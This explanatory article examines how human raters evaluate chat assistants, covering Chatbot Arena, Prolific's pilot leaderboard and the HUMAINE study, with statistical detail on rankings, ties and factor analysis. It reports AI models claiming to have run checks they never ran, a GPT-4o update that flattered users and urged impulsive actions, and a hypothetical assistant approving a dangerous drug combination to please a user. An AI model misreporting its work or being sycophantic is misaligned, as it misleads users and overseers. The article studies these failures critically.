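# How people rate language models on helpfulness, safety, personality, culture and sycophancy

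## What is measured when people rate a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. One way to evaluate these assistants is to have people, called raters, talk to them and report what they thought. In some studies, raters give a single overall verdict. In others, they rate several dimensions separately, such as helpfulness, safety or personality, because an assistant might do well on one and badly on another.

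The most common alternative to human ratings is a benchmark, a set of tasks with checkable answers. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and when people talk about a model's capability they usually mean its benchmark scores. But *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that test questions can leak into models' training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a definitive right answer.

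Researchers also use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a person. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as a way to approximate human preferences, which are expensive to collect. The approximation seems to be better for some questions than others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese compared roughly 100 pairs of answers per language that an AI judge had also compared. When neither called a tie, the person and the judge picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

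In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a far worse result for ratings of whole conversations. Undergraduates chatted with an assistant for about 15 turns and then scored it on ten dimensions, including empathy, trust and curiosity. The best automatic judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.17 with the students' (1 would mean identical orderings, 0 no relation), and that average counts negative correlations as positive. The organisers allowed only small models as judges, so a stronger one might do better. Still, an automatic judge can probably imitate people's choice of the more helpful of two answers much more easily than a student's sense of whether a chatbot had empathy.

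Human raters can give a wrong answer a high rating when they don't recognize the error. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an assistant whether she can use ibuprofen for her back pain. The assistant sympathizes with her and says that ibuprofen is fine, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She doesn't know about the risk and feels looked after, so she gives the answer the highest rating.

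Her marks are a sound measurement of perceived quality, meaning how good raters say a model is, but they don't measure whether the advice was safe. To measure safety, someone has to check the answer against medical knowledge or run a behavioural test, which scores what a model does in set situations without asking users for their impressions. For example, a tester could give the model fifty variants of the ibuprofen question and count the dangerous replies.

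The same gap appears when models carry out tasks for a user. Arena (2026), the company behind a popular leaderboard based on human votes, introduced an index that compares how 27 models behaved across 90,000 such sessions. Arena found, among other failures, that some models claimed to have run checks they had never run. A user who reads only the final message is unlikely to notice this.

The warmth of the ibuprofen answer may also be related to its error. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the instructions for warmer rewrites called for preserving every factual detail while reassuring users and validating their feelings. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A kind answer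 isn't necessarily sycophantic, but the ibuprofen answer would be if, say, the woman had said she hoped to take ibuprofen and the assistant approved for that reason.

### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

With a rating scale, the rater answers a question with a number, for example from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (extremely good). In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two models' answers and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie.

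A rating shows how much people like an assistant, while a comparison shows only which of two they prefer. If one assistant averages 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and another averages 5, people liked both. But suppose two assistants both tell the woman to go ahead with the ibuprofen, one warmly and one curtly. The warm one wins, and the recorded vote would be the same if both answers were excellent instead of dangerous.

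Collecting more comparisons helps, but not with this. Researchers usually turn a pile of votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each language model $m$ a latent skill $\xi_m$, the number that best explains its wins and losses. The probability that model $m$ beats model $m'$ is then

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

A model with a skill of 1 beats a model with a skill of 0 about 73% of the time, and a model with a skill of 11 beats a model with a skill of 10 just as often, because the formula uses only the difference. A large number of votes can therefore show how far apart two models are, but not whether either is good. If every model became worse by the same amount, the leaderboard would not change. To detect a change across all models, the organisers have to keep an old, unchanged model in the comparison and measure new models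 against it.

Levels have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the rater's standard, and standards move. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found an unusually clean way to show this. On the Chatbot Arena website, visitors compare two anonymous answers and can vote that both are bad, which is an absolute verdict. The researchers describe each voter as holding a threshold $r$, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the two answers have perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, the voter rejects both when

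$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

If $r$ goes up, rejections go up, though neither answer has changed.

From May 2023 to August 2024, Arena users cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, so relative judgments held steady. A change in who was voting cannot explain much of the rise, because the same voters also grew harsher over time. Arena identifies voters by network address, so tracking the same voter is approximate.

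Drift on a seven-point scale could be larger or smaller than drift in how often people choose "both are bad." But anyone who compares average ratings from two different years has to account for it, because a model's score can fall when the model gets worse or when people get used to better ones.

*MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, found that AI judges matched human preferences up to 18% better when they compared two answers side by side than when they scored each answer alone. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that side-by-side comparison also made AI judges more easily swayed by assertive, long-winded or sycophantic answers, even when they were told to assess only whether the answer followed the request. Seeing two answers together presumably makes all their differences more noticeable, including irrelevant ones.

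### Correcting a lopsided sample

People who volunteer to rate AI are rarely representative of the public. The standard correction is post-stratification, in which analysts reweight the groups in a sample to match their shares of the population.

Say that 60% of the raters in a study are young, while young people make up 30% of the population. Each young rater then gets a weight of 30/60 = 0.5, and each older rater a weight of 70/40 = 1.75. Now suppose the two groups disagree about two models, which they rate from 1 to 7:

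| | Young raters | Older raters | Raw average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.85 |

Model A leads in the raw data, but weighting the two groups by their proper shares puts Model B ahead without changing any rating. The weights would have made no difference if the groups had agreed.

Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If the older people who join online studies are unusually fond of technology, giving each of them more weight makes that bias worse. Weighting also can't correct the ibuprofen error, because even a perfectly representative sample would know no more about drug interactions than the population does.

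### Human preferences as a training target

Human judgement is used to train models as well as to measure finished ones. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often relies on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly on the preference model.

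In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported telling raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers. The team didn't expect raters to check facts much, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The preference model had similar trouble. In its worst failure on one test, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes over an honest admission of ignorance in response to a question about US presidential elections. Training an assistant on such scores can encourage more answers like the one about ibuprofen.

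OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before the launch, but users' ratings in trials were good and did not reveal the sycophancy, so OpenAI released the update.

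### From two questions to many

Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. To compare helpfulness, raters asked the assistant for advice or help with a task, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. To compare harmfulness, they tried to provoke the assistant into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

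Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately mattered, because a single vote would have mixed the two. A preference model that had learned mainly one did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. However, about 80% of the data came from roughly 20 people, whom the researchers had picked out as their most prolific workers. The researchers largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

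Chatbot Arena, which university researchers opened in spring 2023, is broader. Anyone can visit the site and type any request. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are known do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no practical way to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading standard.

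By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English. Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that the total had passed 82 million votes by mid-2026. The company also shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*, so these votes too are partly a training signal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and other critics have disputed the rankings. But even a flawless ranking would not show why people voted as they did. The site would record the same vote whether a visitor preferred the warm ibuprofen answer for its tone, its length or its (wrong) conclusion.

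More recent studies try to find out why people rate models as they do, and to control who does the rating. *Introducing Prolific's human-centered AI model leaderboard* (Banks, 2025) describes a leaderboard launched in April 2025 by Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters. About 500 people, recruited to resemble the US population, each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting an email, across six anonymous models. They rated each model on seven dimensions: helpfulness, communication, understanding, adaptiveness, trustworthiness, personality, and culture and representation. Prolific then applied post-stratification to the results. Its next project, HUMAINE, replaced these ratings with pairwise comparisons on four dimensions and an overall winner. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the HUMAINE study, which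 had 23,404 participants.

Prolific sponsored the December 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Are AI Benchmarks Telling The Full Story?*, which discussed early data from the HUMAINE leaderboard. According to the show notes, the data show that AI models are getting smarter but performing worse on personality, culture and sycophancy.

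## Which qualities can people tell apart?

Personality and culture were two of the seven dimensions on the leaderboard that Prolific launched in April 2025. Anyone who says that models are getting worse on them assumes that people can judge a model's personality separately from, say, its helpfulness, and that a question containing the word "personality" measures personality. The April study, which later served as the pilot for HUMAINE, is useful for checking both assumptions because Prolific published the questions and analysed how the answers were correlated.

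### Six tasks and seven questions

Gordon (2025), in *How Prolific is building the world's most user-centered LLM leaderboard*, describes the study, in which each of the 514 participants did six tasks: chase up a job application by email, plan a week of meals around a food intolerance, plan a European city break, learn the basics of day trading, think of a birthday present for a friend, and choose a phone or other gadget to buy. Participants used a different model for each task and exchanged at least four messages with it before rating it. The six anonymous models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1. Prolific randomly varied which model went with which task, so that no model got mostly easy tasks.

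The tasks required back-and-forth with the model. For the meal plan, people had to use their actual budget and tastes, replace dishes they disliked, and keep going until they would feel confident following the plan.

After each task, the rater answered one main question per dimension on a scale from 1 to 7. Each main question had three narrower follow-up questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dimension | What the three narrower questions covered |
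|---|---|
| Helpfulness | reaching the rater's goal; covering the whole request; useful suggestions |
| Communication | fitting tone; natural conversation; right amount of detail and jargon |
| Understanding | reading the request correctly; keeping track of context; catching what the rater left unsaid |
| Adaptiveness | adjusting to feedback; clearing up misunderstandings; building on earlier messages |
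| Trustworthiness | consistency; the rater's confidence in the information; openness about limitations |
| Personality | consistency; how well defined it was; honesty, empathy or fairness |
| Culture and representation | fit with the rater's culture, viewpoint or values; noticing when culture mattered; freedom from stereotypes |

Prolific used a regression to predict how people of a given age, sex, ethnicity, education, party and type of neighbourhood would rate each model on each dimension, then applied post-stratification. The result was a score from 0 to 100. A model's overall score was the unweighted average of its seven main scores, so having a recognizable personality counted as much as being helpful.

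It is harder to tell whether the models scored lower on personality and culture than on helpfulness. Prolific put the scores on an interactive leaderboard. Gordon's article and Banks's announcement explain the method but give no scores, and the later account of the pilot by Petrova and colleagues gives no averages. These documents therefore can't support a claim that the models did badly on personality or culture. Even a low score would be hard to interpret because of how Prolific worded the questions.

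### What a low score would mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a question measures the quality it names. Psychologists needed the idea because they study abstract things, such as personality traits, with survey questions that are often noisy and vague (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, notes that validity, strictly speaking, belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. The same answers can therefore support one conclusion well and another poorly.

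For most dimensions, Prolific asked people to rate the quality overall, but for personality it asked: "How good was the model at displaying a distinct and recognizable personality?" Someone who took this question literally would give a 7 to an obnoxious model with an unmistakable manner, and perhaps a 3 to a pleasant model that sounds like every other assistant. A low average could easily mean that people found the models bland.

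Blandness may even have been right for some of the tasks. In the job application task, raters were supposed to make the email sound more like themselves, and a model that didn't add its own personality would have done that well. The third of the narrower questions is on a different subject, whether the responses "aligned with your expectations of honesty, empathy, or fairness". A rater who found the model kind but evasive had to give one rating for both qualities.

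*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates the everyday concept, the precise version of it that researchers decide to measure, the instrument, and the resulting numbers. Prolific's question is a reasonable instrument for distinctiveness. It would be a mistake to read the numbers as a rating of personality in the everyday sense, which also includes warmth, humour and whether anyone would want to spend time with the model.

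The culture question has a different weakness. It asked how well the model understood the rater's background and culture, and it came after every task, including the email and the gadget. Culture could plausibly matter to a meal plan, but many people comparing headphones would have had nothing to go on. Gordon describes no option for saying that the matter hadn't come up. Suppose all the raters are satisfied and would give the model a 6 for anything it actually did, but 60% of them saw no sign of culture either way and choose the midpoint, 4. The average is then

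$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 6 = 4.8$$

which is 1.2 points below helpfulness, although the model made no cultural mistake. Prolific could check for this by comparing the culture ratings from the meal plans with those from the gadget task. If the second group clusters around 4, the low average is mostly an artefact.

These two cases are examples of Messick's two main threats to validity. A measure can leave out part of the quality, as the personality question does, or its scores can depend on something other than the quality, such as whether the task touched on culture at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of another example of the second threat, which is that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or sheer length.

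The study had no question about sycophancy, and sycophantic models would have scored higher on several of the questions it did have. For example, if a rater has decided that day trading will cover the rent, a model that objects and then gives in has both adjusted to feedback and moved closer to the rater's viewpoint. Only on the question about honesty, empathy or fairness might giving in have lowered the model's score, and the rater could still have given it a high mark there for empathy. The study therefore can't show whether models were sycophantic or were becoming more so.

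### Thirty ratings, perhaps four qualities

Thirty ratings don't necessarily contain thirty pieces of information. If everyone who finds a model useful also finds its answers complete, one of those two questions is redundant. Factor analysis is a way of finding such overlaps. It starts with the correlation between every pair of ratings and tries to reproduce all of them from a few hidden quantities, the factors. With a single factor $f$, the model for rating $i$ is

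$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ is how closely the rating follows the factor and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to that rating. Two ratings with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Here is a made-up example with four ratings: usefulness, completeness, tone and naturalness.

| | Usefulness with completeness | Tone with naturalness | Either of the first two with either of the last two | Eigenvalues |
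|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters separate content from style | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Raters don't separate them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

An eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor accounts for, in units of one rating's variation, so the four eigenvalues add up to 4. A common rule of thumb is to keep only factors with eigenvalues above 1, since a factor below 1 accounts for less variation than a single rating does. This rule keeps two factors in the first row and one in the second.

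Petrova and colleagues applied this to the pilot's 30 ratings, which were the 28 in the table of questions plus the likelihood of using the model again and its perceived speed. They first checked that the ratings overlapped enough to be analyzed this way. The usual measure, KMO, runs from 0 to 1 and came out at 0.931, which they describe as excellent. But a high KMO means only that the ratings overlap a lot. If one vague impression lay behind all 30 ratings and gave every pair a correlation of 0.5, KMO would be above 0.99.

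Four factors had eigenvalues above 1. Analyses with three and five factors gave an impossible result, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in some ratings. The researchers attributed this to extracting too many factors or to problematic questions. Extracting too many factors could explain why the five-factor analysis failed, but is unlikely to explain why the three-factor one did, so some of the questions were probably problematic.

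They also tested their own theory that the ratings reflected five qualities: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. The theory failed because the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning and understanding was 1.006, and no real correlation can exceed 1.

An estimate can exceed 1 because it includes a correction for random error in the ratings. In its simplest form, the correction divides the observed correlation by a figure based on each scale's reliability, meaning the share of its variation that isn't error:

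$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.95 and reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95, the corrected correlation is about 1.005. (These inputs are invented, and the analysis software uses a more elaborate method.) The ratings of effectiveness agreed with the ratings of reasoning about as well as each set agreed with itself, so the answers showed no distinction between getting the job done and reasoning well.

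Petrova and colleagues settled on four dimensions, which HUMAINE then used. For each, they report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a group of ratings moves together. For $k$ ratings with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, and equal variation in each rating, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Running the formula backwards gives the average correlations in the last column.

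| Final dimension | Number of ratings | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

These alphas are very high, but they don't show that the four dimensions are distinct, because alpha depends only on the ratings within a group. If the eight ratings of task performance had a correlation of just 0.5 with the six ratings of fluidity, people would be telling the two qualities apart, yet alpha for all fourteen ratings combined would still be 0.96. If the correlation between the groups were 0.8, people couldn't tell the two apart at all, and the combined alpha would be 0.98.

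The researchers' final list separates adaptiveness from task performance, even though they write that task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness seemed to form one closely related construct in the pilot, with trust and safety somewhat more distinct. They say they wanted to balance the evidence with conceptual detail. That is a fair reason to ask two questions, but it isn't evidence that people will answer them differently.

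Personality and culture are no longer listed separately. The description of communication style includes one word about personality, and none of the four descriptions mentions culture.

To show that two dimensions differ, researchers need what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls convergent and discriminant validity, meaning that a measure correlates with measures of similar things and only with those. For example, Mendonça and colleagues had students rate chatbots separately on skill, talent and capability. Those three ratings should agree almost perfectly, and each should agree much less with a rating of how repetitive the chatbot was. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) runs such checks on 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks.

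Petrova and colleagues don't report the most important numbers for the pilot, the correlations between its four final dimensions. They also don't list which ratings went into each dimension. This illustrates the problem raised in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which argues that validity is hard to examine without the answers to individual questions.

### A halo, or good all round?

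The ratings may have moved together so closely because of the halo effect, in which a general impression colours people's ratings of separate qualities. For example, a rater who likes the meal plan would also mark the model up for trust and personality. Alternatively, the qualities themselves may go together. A model that understands what someone can't eat is likely to produce a more useful plan and handle objections to it better. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because it works from the correlations between ratings and both explanations predict the same ones.

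Pooling answers from people who give everything a 6 and people who give everything a 4 makes all the ratings correlate, even without a halo effect. Expectations could have a similar effect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's evaluations of language models reflect what they expected more than how the model performed. Hiding the models' names, as Prolific did, removes expectations about brands but not a person's general enthusiasm for AI. Since each participant in the pilot rated six models, an analyst could subtract each person's average from their ratings and see how much correlation remained. The published account doesn't mention this step.

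Prolific's *HUMAINE* switched to pairwise comparisons on the grounds that they are more reliable than abstract scores. The switch mainly corrects for generous raters, since nobody can favour both models at once. It doesn't correct for the halo effect, because a rater who prefers one model can still choose it on every dimension.

That seems to happen a lot. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, a single factor explains 65% of the variation across the four dimensions and the overall winner. The pattern is nearly identical across countries, age groups and ethnicities. Prolific calls this a halo effect, which the analysis can't establish, for the same reason as in the pilot. The 65% figure also includes the overall winner, which is bound to agree with the other four answers if people consider those qualities when they choose.

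In about 42% of individual votes with an overall winner, the rater preferred that model on every dimension, with at most one tie. In another 41%, the rater preferred the winner on some dimensions and rated the models equal on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the rater preferred the losing model on at least one dimension. Some of these mixed votes may be careless clicks, but Prolific found that those involving trust clustered in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, which carelessness wouldn't explain. So people can tell some of these qualities apart when the difference matters to the conversation.

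*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) offers a hint that human raters see qualities as more closely related than they are in the text. When people labelled 200 pieces of AI-written feedback for students, several dimensions of quality rose and fell together. When language models labelled 2,000 pieces, most pairs of dimensions had correlations near zero. If the qualities went together in the text, the models' labels should have correlated too. But the models may have labelled poorly, and random labels would also be uncorrelated.

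An experiment could settle whether people can tell two qualities apart by changing one and leaving the other alone. Researchers could write four versions of a meal plan for someone who can't eat gluten: correct and warm, correct and curt, and the same two with wheat pasta added. Each rater would see one version, chosen at random, and answer separate questions about whether the plan avoids gluten and whether the model was pleasant. Raters would be showing a halo effect if warmth raised the marks for avoiding gluten on the same plan, or if the pasta lowered the marks for pleasantness. If each change affected only the rating for that quality, it would mean people can separate the two, and the correlations in ordinary conversations would probably come from models doing several things well or badly at once.

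The narrow wording matters. "Was the plan helpful?" wouldn't work, because a kind explanation might make a plan easier to follow, and a rater would then be right to give it extra credit.

A cheaper alternative is to have different people rate different dimensions of the same transcripts, so that nobody's rating of helpfulness can influence their rating of personality. If the correlations between dimensions disappear, that influence caused them, but if they remain, the result is ambiguous, because a fluent style could have raised both groups' ratings.

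## How does the HUMAINE study rank models, and what did it find?

HUMAINE keeps the four final dimensions from the pilot but changes most of the rest of the study. Petrova and colleagues collected 119,890 pairwise judgements about 28 models from 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each session produced five judgements, one for each dimension and one for the overall winner, so the ranking is based on about 24,000 comparisons.

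### What the raters did

Prolific told participants to choose any topic relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. They saw two anonymous models side by side, with a single text box that sent every message to both. Both replies appeared as the models wrote them, so participants could see when one was slower. After at least three turns, they answered each of the five questions by choosing Model A, Model B or a tie. The median session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned £9 an hour. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked for one-word messages, abrupt changes of subject and attempts to game the system, and warned participants when it detected them.

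The shared text box can produce odd conversations. Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. Model A responds with a question about the type of tap, while Model B gives instructions for every type. If the person replies "a mixer tap", that reply also goes to Model B, even though it answers only Model A's question. Petrova and colleagues accepted this because separate conversations could have diverged too much to compare. But the design probably suits some styles of conversation better than others, and it isn't obvious which.

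Three turns is more than the average of 1.3 on Chatbot Arena, but still a short conversation. A rater can't tell in 15 minutes whether a model will keep the same manner over weeks or lose track of a long project.

Prolific aimed for about 1,000 participants in each of 22 groups. The US and the UK each had three age groups and four ethnic groups. The US also had three political groups (Democrats, Republicans and Independents), and the UK had five, one for supporters of each of five parties. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a 60-year-old Black Labour supporter could do the study three times.

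The figure of 23,404 participants therefore probably counts some people more than once. An earlier version by Petrova and colleagues reported 21,352 participants, and Prolific's first release gave the same number for completed sets of judgements. Both could be right only if nobody took part twice. By June 2026, the project had more than 50,000 votes with an overall winner, from only 23,707 people according to Prolific.

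The study's formulas have no term for the individual rater, although two votes from one person usually carry less information than votes from two people. The real uncertainty in the ranking is therefore probably somewhat larger than published. Outsiders can't easily correct this because the public data identify each conversation but not each rater.

### How TrueSkill chose the pairs

Prolific used a procedure based on TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players in online Xbox games, to choose which pairs of models to compare. The 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so spreading 1,000 comparisons evenly within a group would have given each pair fewer than three.

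TrueSkill tracks each player's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. In the standard version, a newcomer starts with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another, the winner moves to about 29.4 and the loser to about 20.6, and the uncertainty of both falls to about 7.2. A surprising result changes the estimates more than an expected one, and each new result changes them less as the uncertainty shrinks.

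Prolific ran a separate tournament in each of the 22 groups and favoured pairs of models with similar estimated skill. Such pairs are more informative, because another win for a very strong model over a very weak one adds almost no information. But this pairing makes raw win rates misleading, since an excellent model that mostly faces other excellent models might win only half its comparisons. It probably also raises tie rates a little, because similar models are harder to tell apart.

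### From votes to skills

TrueSkill only chose the pairs. To turn the votes into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which has no place for ties in its basic form. As *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) explains, analysts often get round this by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. The Davidson model instead gives ties a probability of their own. If $\eta$ is model A's advantage over model B, the version in HUMAINE is

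$$p(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}$$

$$Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Each dimension has its own $\nu$, which describes how readily people call a tie. When two models are evenly matched, $\eta$ is 0 and the probability of a tie is $\nu/(2+\nu)$. A tie rate of 10%, roughly the rate for the overall winner, then implies that $\nu$ is about 0.22. A tie rate of 65%, roughly the rate for trust, ethics and safety, implies that it is about 3.71.

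Suppose model A has an advantage of 0.3 on both questions. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point.

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ties ($\nu$ = 0.22) | 58% | 10% | 32% | 0.63 |
| Many ties ($\nu$ = 3.71) | 23% | 64% | 13% | 0.55 |

In both rows, about 65% of the people who picked a winner chose model A. Its advantage looks smaller in the second row only because most people called a tie, which gives each model half a point.

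A model's leaderboard score is the sum of its expected points against every other model. In a field of 28, an average model scores 13.5 of a possible 27. A model with an advantage of 0.3 over every opponent would score about 17.1 where ties are rare and 14.9 where they are common. Common ties pull scores toward the average, so narrow gaps on trust don't mean that people who noticed a difference were divided about which model was better.

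The formula has known weaknesses in how it handles ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) treated ties more flexibly and reduced prediction errors by two orders of magnitude compared with Davidson's model and another older one. HUMAINE's version uses one $\nu$ per dimension for all pairs and all raters, although some people are much more willing to call a tie than others. Prolific later found that using a rater's past votes to predict whether they would call a tie raised the prediction score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

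It's less clear how much this affects the ranking. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that rankings from the basic Bradley-Terry model did poorly when many comparisons were ties. But in a simulation that added ties to one dataset, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 when half the outcomes were ties. The result depended on how close the models were and on the number of comparisons. HUMAINE's trust question had 65% ties, which is more than the simulation covered.

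The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer model A to B and B to C, the formula can't represent a preference for C over A. That could easily happen if A beats B on warmth, B beats C on detail, and C beats A on accuracy. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that fitting such a formula to circular preferences can produce unstable or distorted rankings.

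### Adjusting for age, ethnicity and politics

Older people might like a model that younger people find dull. To allow for this, HUMAINE gives each model a baseline skill $\theta$ and small adjustments for the rater's groups. Model A's advantage over model B for a particular rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_A - \Delta u_B)$$

where $\Delta u_A$ is the sum of model A's adjustments for that rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on roughly the same scale as the effect of one. Each dimension has its own set of skills, which add up to zero and so, as in any Bradley-Terry ranking, show only how models stand relative to each other.

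Estimating the adjustments is difficult because small groups produce erratic results. Suppose two models are equally popular overall, but 60% of one group's votes favour the first. With 50 votes, a result at least that favourable to the first model would happen by chance about one time in ten, but with 1,000 votes it would be very unlikely.

HUMAINE handles this with partial pooling. It treats the adjustments for, say, all age groups as draws from one bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width, $\tau$, from the votes. It then pulls each estimate towards zero, most strongly where there is least data. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a simplified calculation (without the $\sqrt{3}$) would reduce the 60% to about 53% for the group with 50 votes, but only to 59% for the group with 1,000. The researchers started by assuming that $\tau$ would average about 0.08, which is cautious because it takes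 consistent evidence to produce a large difference between groups.

The last step is post-stratification, which HUMAINE applies to the adjustments and not to the individual votes. Suppose a model has a baseline skill of 0.20, with adjustments of +0.15 among young people, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.15 among older people. If those groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population, the average adjustment is

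$$0.28 \times 0.15 + 0.32 \times 0 - 0.40 \times 0.15 = -0.018$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives about −0.01, so the model's skill in the population is 0.19. The age groups disagree noticeably, but their disagreements nearly cancel out, so weighting makes little difference here. HUMAINE weights by fewer characteristics than the pilot, which included sex and education in its weighting.

The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates for every combination of two characteristics. They calculated what share of the variation came from interactions, meaning departures from simple addition. In the US, the share was 7% for age and politics and 41% for age and ethnicity. In the UK, it was 50% for politics and ethnicity.

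These percentages make the interactions sound more serious than they are, and much of the apparent interaction could be noise. In the US, the largest interaction changed a tie rate by only 2 percentage points. The smallest US combination had about 170 observations, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points if the tie rate is 10%. The largest UK interaction was 8.5 points, but some combinations there had very few observations. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, provided only 26, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

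A bigger problem is that the analysis tests tie rates, while the formula adds up effects on which model people prefer. Two groups could declare ties equally often and still prefer opposite models, so the analysis can't show that the additive assumption holds, though it might.

### Gemini's lead, and how to read it

Petrova and colleagues rank Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. In the earlier version of the study, which had 27 models, the probability was 97%. To calculate these probabilities, the researchers draw many sets of skill scores for the models that are plausible given the votes, and count how often each model comes first.

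A model can have a high probability of being first with only a small lead. Suppose its estimated skill on trust is 0.05 higher than that of its only serious rival, and the standard error of the difference is also 0.05. The probability that it is better is then about 84%, but if 65% of their comparisons are ties, its expected share of the points against that rival is only 50.9%.

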